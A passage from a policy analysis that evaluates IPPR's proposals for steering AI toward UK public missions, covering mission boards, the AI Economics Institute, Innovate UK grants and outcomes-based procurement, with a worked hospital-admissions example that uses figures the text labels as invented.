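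IPPR can answer part of this objection. BloombergGPT was a specialised model, but a specialised product can run on a general model, as CUBE's does. A chatbot can advise a patient to exercise, but it can't book a place on a local exercise programme unless someone has connected it to the programme. Powell and Jung accept that markets "will eventually fill some gaps" and expect the slowest progress where public value is high but profits are low. This is easier to defend than a claim that markets will fail.

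A clear market failure may also have a simpler remedy than choosing which technologies to support. In a footnote, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan discuss charging drivers according to pollution and congestion. Such a charge would make shared and low-carbon travel more attractive, and companies could then decide how to provide it. The charge would do less for people who cannot afford to travel.

### Whether government can choose well

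Acemoglu and colleagues are fairly optimistic about steering in health and education, because the state already pays for much of both. Public insurance programmes cover 43 per cent of American health spending. The economists cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records. The share of hospitals using these records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that government can spread a technology once it knows which one it wants. Choosing which new ideas deserve support is harder, and they warn that public money can "short-circuit the competitive process" that separates good ideas from bad ones.

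In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023) think missions are usually the wrong approach. They introduce a book of essays by critics of mission-based policy, who mainly argue that officials lack the knowledge to pick the right projects and, unlike entrepreneurs, get no market feedback when they are wrong. The critics also argue that the incentives are poor, because politicians gain from announcing grand goals and established companies are good at winning the money. Henrekson and colleagues would prefer government to set fair general rules and let many firms experiment.

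One chapter reviews 49 missions from around the world. The people who described them called a third successes and 8 per cent failures, and the rest were still running. Only about half had a deadline. None had an evaluation that compared costs with benefits or covered what else the money could have achieved.

Another chapter covers the American campaign to end homelessness, which had clear targets and involved many organisations, much as supporters of missions recommend. Federal spending doubled between 2010 and 2022, but the number of homeless people hardly changed. Brazil's attempt to revive shipbuilding went worse, with employment growing from 1,900 in 2000 to 82,500 in 2014, then falling to 46,000 by 2016 after a series of corruption scandals.

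This evidence has limits too. The editors set out to challenge missions and present these cases as failures. Homelessness might have risen without the American programme, and the 49 missions were not properly evaluated, so it is unclear whether they worked. But these cases are still a serious problem for anyone who wants more missions, because after decades of such programmes their supporters should have better evidence.

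Powell and Jung answer some of these criticisms. They want sector experts to help choose the problems. They also want small trials before large commitments, and no single grand plan. They believe Britain has enough capacity to run missions if it keeps them narrow. Their British example is the AI Exemplars programme, which tests AI in health, education and justice. Yet they admit that many of its projects aim to improve operations, the same thing IPPR criticises in private firms. Government, too, seems to find these uses easiest to start with.

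The economist Diane Coyle contributed a chapter to the critics' book, but she thinks missions make most sense where organisations need to coordinate, provided each mission addresses a specific problem. By that standard, community health systems are a good candidate, since a company cannot sell software to link doctors, employers and schools until they agree to work together. The case for a mission to support EatingAI is much weaker, because it needs only people with phones who want to eat better.

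## The four recommendations and what government has done

Two of Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's four recommendations would help officials decide where to steer AI, and the other two are ways to steer it. Government can do this through technology push, which supports the supply of new products, for example with grants, and demand pull, which creates buyers for them.

| Recommendation | Who would carry it out | Examples IPPR cites |
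|---|---|---|
| Track what AI is used for | A new unit shared by DSIT, the Treasury, the business department and the Government Office for Science | None |
| Break missions into specific problems | Mission boards working across departments | Australia's drought mission |
| Technology push | Innovate UK and the British Business Bank | Japan's Strategic Innovation Promotion Programme |
| Demand pull | Every department that buys goods and services, Innovate UK and the British Business Bank | Covid-19 vaccines, offshore wind, Finnish public buildings, German energy loans |

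By December 2026 the government had created something close to the tracking unit that IPPR recommended. But the mission boards, which were supposed to coordinate much of the rest, had lost most of their importance.

### Tracking what AI is used for

The proposed unit would monitor which problems companies use AI to solve and report where the gaps are. It would later develop scenarios for jobs and industries, and check whether policies meant to steer AI were working. The Institute for the Future of Work had also called for such a body.

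The government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study that ran alongside the unit and measured how much AI raises people's productivity on common work tasks. These measurements are useful for forecasting economic effects, but they don't show which tasks businesses choose to use AI for.

In June the unit became part of the AI Economics Institute, a joint body of the Treasury and DSIT. Its chair is Simon Johnson. Since 2023, IPPR has cited his work with Daron Acemoglu in arguing for steering AI. The institute provides evidence and does not set policy, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have agreed to share insights with it about how people in Britain use AI. This arrangement resembles the monitoring hub IPPR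 proposed in 2023, but IPPR wanted the hub to have something like a financial supervisor's access to company data, while the institute depends on companies' cooperation.

The institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), comes close to IPPR's diagnosis. It notes that most existing estimates cover what AI might be able to do, and calls for evidence on "the extent and nature of actual deployment". The institute plans to build dashboards on AI adoption for use across government. But its priority questions are about productivity, wages, market concentration and trade, and it has no stated plan to sort uses of AI by public purpose. A dashboard could therefore show that AI use in healthcare had doubled, but not whether the new uses were for preventing illness or processing invoices.

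Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), 37 organisations, including HSBC, Rolls-Royce and Octopus Energy, voluntarily share aggregated data that "may include use-cases". The agreement offers the best chance of learning what organisations use AI for, but each firm decides what to provide and has little reason to report uses that failed or led to job losses. The signatories are also mostly large companies, so they don't represent British business as a whole.

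Economists outside government overlook similar questions. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle complains that almost all economic studies of AI are about its potential to raise productivity, and few are about what the higher productivity will be for.

The institute's own position is uncertain because Burnham abolished DSIT, one of its two parent departments, in July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the institute. Two weeks after the announcement, a committee of MPs was still asking where DSIT's staff would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

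### Breaking missions into problems

IPPR's example starts from the health mission's goal of halving the regional gap in healthy life expectancy by 2035. It narrows this to prevention, then childhood health, then the food environment, meaning the food available to young people. Improving the food environment should reduce obesity, and it is a specific enough goal for a company to work on. Hypothetically, a firm could design software to help a school caterer plan healthy meals within a fixed budget.

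Each step relies on a claim about cause and effect. The 2035 deadline also matters, because a ten-year-old in 2025 will be only 20 by then, well before most obesity-related illnesses usually appear. Officials judged on the target would have good reason to spend the money on people in their fifties, even if better childhood health would do more good in the long run.

The precedent comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which set out to reduce the impact of drought by 30 per cent by 2030 and divided the work into farm innovation, regional resilience and tools for managing risk. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan take this example from a 2021 OECD report, so it shows how to organise a mission but not whether the approach reduced the damage from drought. They promised further work on how to break down Britain's missions. A year later, Powell and Jung still listed IPPR's paper on AI and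 health as forthcoming.

### What happened to the missions

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted mission boards to have real decision-making powers, so that they could set priorities for every department involved in a problem. They said the existing boards had little influence on departments or innovation agencies. The government moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, seven months after the report, when the boards stopped being Cabinet committees.

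Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Mission Boards*, a written answer to Parliament, said that the government remained committed to the missions and that the boards had become "delivery-focused forums" led by the relevant secretary of state. Later answers suggest that little was left of some boards. Jones (2026), in *Mission Boards*, told Parliament in March that the Safer Streets Mission Board had not met since the change, although a separate board chaired by a civil servant met every month. Smyth (2026), in *Health Mission Board*, was asked for the dates of the health board's meetings but gave none, and said that the health department's own board provided oversight. A department's board is poorly placed to settle priorities between departments, as IPPR wanted.

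Outside judgements are harsher. Hannah White of the Institute for Government argues in *Keir Starmer failed to make government work better* that mission-led government never became a reality. Turner, Weinberg and colleagues write in *Andy Burnham must act boldly, and early* that the missions architecture "folded within 18 months".

Burnham does not appear to have formally abolished the five missions, but he has shown no sign of governing by them. In September, he set out his direction in his *PM statement to the House of Commons* (2026) without mentioning the missions or AI. He promised a ten-year plan that would include stronger public control over essentials such as energy and water. The plan is due before Christmas, according to PoliticsHome's *PM Confirms His Ten-Year Plan Will Be Published Before Christmas* (2026), and will have more detail on a national care service, according to Taylor,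 Meakin-Durrant and Thompson's *Ten-year plan for Britain to be published before Christmas, Burnham says* (2026).

IPPR's method could work with this plan, because the method needs long-term goals but not Starmer's five in particular. A national care service could be broken down into problems such as preventing falls at home. Someone would still have to coordinate the work, and the Institute for Government's *Andy Burnham's 10-year plan* argues that the plan needs a "delivery architecture".

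### Grants, finance and computing power

Technology push would start with Innovate UK's funding competitions. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan find that these are often very open-ended and unconnected to other departments' work. They want applications judged partly on whether a project addresses a mission problem.

The maker of the school-meals software could then win a grant from Innovate UK and get priority access to publicly funded computing power and to the National Data Library, a planned collection of public data. If the product worked, the British Business Bank could help the company grow. IPPR would begin with health, where the problems are clearest. It would also leave some funding not tied to missions, because the missions don't cover everything important and much basic research serves many purposes.

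The evidence on grants is more mixed than this plan implies. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite a multi-country review that found grants aimed at specific challenges led to more radical innovations, while broad grants to small firms were effective at spreading existing innovations. If clinics mainly need help using AI that already exists, broad grants may be the better choice.

Coordination has also failed before. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan draw on a 2025 study of UKRI by McLaren and Kattel, and on a 2021 review of industrial policy by Coyle and Muhtar. Innovate UK supported many health projects, but most had no link to the health department's work, and the agency had no overall account of how its spending served wider government goals. No senior body connected the innovation agencies with departments. An earlier programme, the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, had started to address this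 but no longer exists. Coyle and Muhtar blame part of the problem on a habit of ending programmes before anyone can learn from them.

This history also shows a risk in IPPR's advice, which is to keep what works but restructure Innovate UK around missions. If Innovate UK had done that in spring 2025, it would have reorganised around boards that lost their Cabinet status before the end of the year.

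IPPR cites Japan's Strategic Innovation Promotion Programme as an example of a better approach. The programme combines research funding with regulatory reform, public purchasing and plans for bringing results to market. IPPR credits it with successes in disaster resilience, energy and cybersecurity, but gives no figures and doesn't compare it with ordinary research funding.

Burnham's reorganisation could help or hinder this kind of coordination. The enlarged business department is meant to support companies from basic research through to growth, with closer links to the British Business Bank. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office will lead overall strategy. But responsibility for AI is now split between three departments. The Cabinet Office handles strategy and public sector adoption, the business department handles adoption elsewhere, and the culture department runs the incubator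 whose engineers build AI tools for government. Ball (2026) warns in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that responsibility for AI policy may be divided so widely that nobody can keep control of it.

### Buying fewer hospital admissions

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan emphasise demand pull most, especially outcomes-based procurement. Under this approach, a public body specifies the result it wants and lets suppliers decide how to achieve it, whereas normally it would specify a product, such as software with certain features. The Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, allows this. IPPR suggests a few trial contracts each year, training for procurement officials, and a small central fund so that departments don't bear all the risk.

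Powell and Jung give "reduced hospital admissions" as an example of a result government could buy, but don't explain how the contract would work. The following example uses invented figures. A regional NHS body identifies 10,000 people at high risk of an emergency admission and randomly assigns half of them to a company that predicts who will fall ill and arranges early help. The other half get usual care. The service costs the company £200,000 a year to run. The NHS pays the company £3,000 for each admission avoided, compared with the £4,000 an admission normally costs.

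| Admissions avoided | Company receives | Company's profit or loss | NHS saving after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | −£200,000 | £0 |
| 50 | £150,000 | −£50,000 | £50,000 |
| 100 | £300,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The company bears nearly all the risk. A large supplier might accept this, but a start-up could go bankrupt waiting for the first payment, so the NHS would probably have to pay part in advance. The NHS may also save less than £4,000 per avoided admission, because a hospital with 100 fewer admissions still has to pay for its staff and buildings. The NHS saves the full amount only if the hospital can cut those costs or put the free beds to equally good use.

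Measuring the reduction is harder still, because chance affects the result. Suppose the usual-care group has 1,000 admissions and the company's group has 900, and the service did prevent 100. If admissions are independent events, the standard error of the difference is √(1,000 + 900), or about 44. In 95 per cent of trials, the measured reduction would therefore fall between about 15 and 185, and the payment between £45,000 and £555,000. With ten times as many people, the range would be much narrower in proportion, from about 730 to 1,270 for a true reduction of 1,000. Small pilots are a sensible way to limit spending, but their results are too imprecise to be a good basis for paying a supplier.

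Leaving out the comparison group would make things worse. People often enter a high-risk group after an unusually bad year, and many would improve anyway. If the company's 5,000 patients had 1,400 admissions the year before, the company would appear to have prevented 500 admissions instead of 100 in a before-and-after comparison. The contract would also need safeguards against keeping people who need hospital care out of hospital.

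Such a contract remains possible, but the buyer needs statisticians and a lot of patience. Powell and Jung report that government capacity for buying new technology this way is "still highly limited".

### Vaccines, wind farms and electric cars

The precedents IPPR cites worked partly because their outcomes were easier to specify. During the pandemic, governments promised to buy Covid-19 vaccines that met a minimum efficacy, typically around 50 per cent, and were approved by the American regulator. Trials could measure efficacy within months by comparing vaccinated people with those given a placebo. The US government also paid directly for development and manufacturing, so companies did not carry the risk alone.

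Offshore wind is simpler still, because a meter can record how much electricity a wind farm produces. European governments guaranteed the price, and costs fell by more than 60 per cent between 2010 and 2021. IPPR explains that subsidies can lower costs because firms get better at making things as they make more of them. This is less obviously true of software, which is already cheap to copy. Practice is most likely to lower the cost of fitting AI into the daily work of a clinic or school.

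The closest match may be Germany's development bank, KfW, which turns part of a loan into a grant when a borrower meets an energy standard. IPPR wants the British Business Bank to test similar cheap loans for AI adoption. Finnish councils have likewise specified the energy performance of new buildings and left the design to the builders. But energy use is easy to measure, and there is no equivalent standard for AI that improves public health.

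Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also cite American tax credits for electric cars, worth up to $7,500 each. Sales would have been about 29 per cent lower without the credits. That is a large effect, but about 71 in every 100 buyers would have bought an electric car anyway. If every buyer received the full credit, each additional sale cost the government $7,500 ÷ 0.29, or nearly $26,000. A general subsidy for AI could be even more wasteful, since the share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year without one. This supports IPPR's preference for limiting subsidies to specific uses that serve a mission.

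### IPPR's wider agenda in 2026

By April 2026 IPPR was asking for much more than grants and better purchasing. Powell and Jung want governments to place AI engineers in schools, hospitals and councils to find out what staff need before anyone commits to a large project. Britain's Ministry of Justice has already tried this. The proposal is a good answer to the worry that officials know too little to choose well, because people close to the problem would make more of the choices.

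Powell and Jung also propose creating markets through regulation. Britain already requires car makers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles. They suggest a similar rule for data centres, requiring a growing share to use AI to shift their electricity demand away from peak hours. Meters can record this shift, so it is easier to measure than a fall in hospital admissions.

Other proposals concern who controls AI and who gains from it. Powell and Jung want the Competition and Markets Authority to make more use of its powers over dominant technology companies, for instance by requiring Google to negotiate fair terms with publishers whose work appears in its AI answers. They think the government is moving in the wrong direction, noting that it replaced the authority's chair with a former Amazon executive.

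IPPR wants the tax system to reward firms for making workers more productive instead of automating their jobs. The two are hard to tell apart. Researchers working with Anthropic's data already disagree about what counts as automation, and a tax office would have to settle the question with companies that had a financial interest in the answer.

Finally, Powell and Jung want the public to own a stake in AI and receive some of the returns as dividends or help with changing jobs. They see the government's Sovereign AI Fund as a starting point. It launched in April 2026 with £500 million, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. That is about £7 for each person in Britain, so even if the fund doubled in value, each person would gain only about £7. A fund meant to protect people who lose their jobs to AI would have to be far larger.

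Powell and Jung judge governments' progress by comparing what governments have done for public value with what they have done to speed up AI. They consider small trials in public services the most advanced part of the agenda, but complain that many are modest, including a tool that converts text to British spelling. Governments still measure success mainly by investment and the growth of the AI sector. Powell and Jung do not propose a figure to replace these measures, so it is hard to say how much public value would be enough.

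The adoption plans that the government published two months later only partly meet IPPR's criticism. Specialists called AI Champions wrote them for particular industries. The plans consistently favour using AI to support workers' expertise, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, which fits IPPR's position on jobs. But plans for separate industries are not designed to solve problems like childhood obesity, which cut across several of them. The chancellor's NHS example in the speech launching the plans, *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, was voice technology that frees up time for patient care. That is worthwhile, but it is another improvement to how hospitals already work.

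The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* reports that the barrier to adoption firms mention most often, cited by 71 per cent, is that they haven't identified a use for AI. This helps IPPR's case, because a well-defined public problem with a paying customer would give some of those firms a use for AI.
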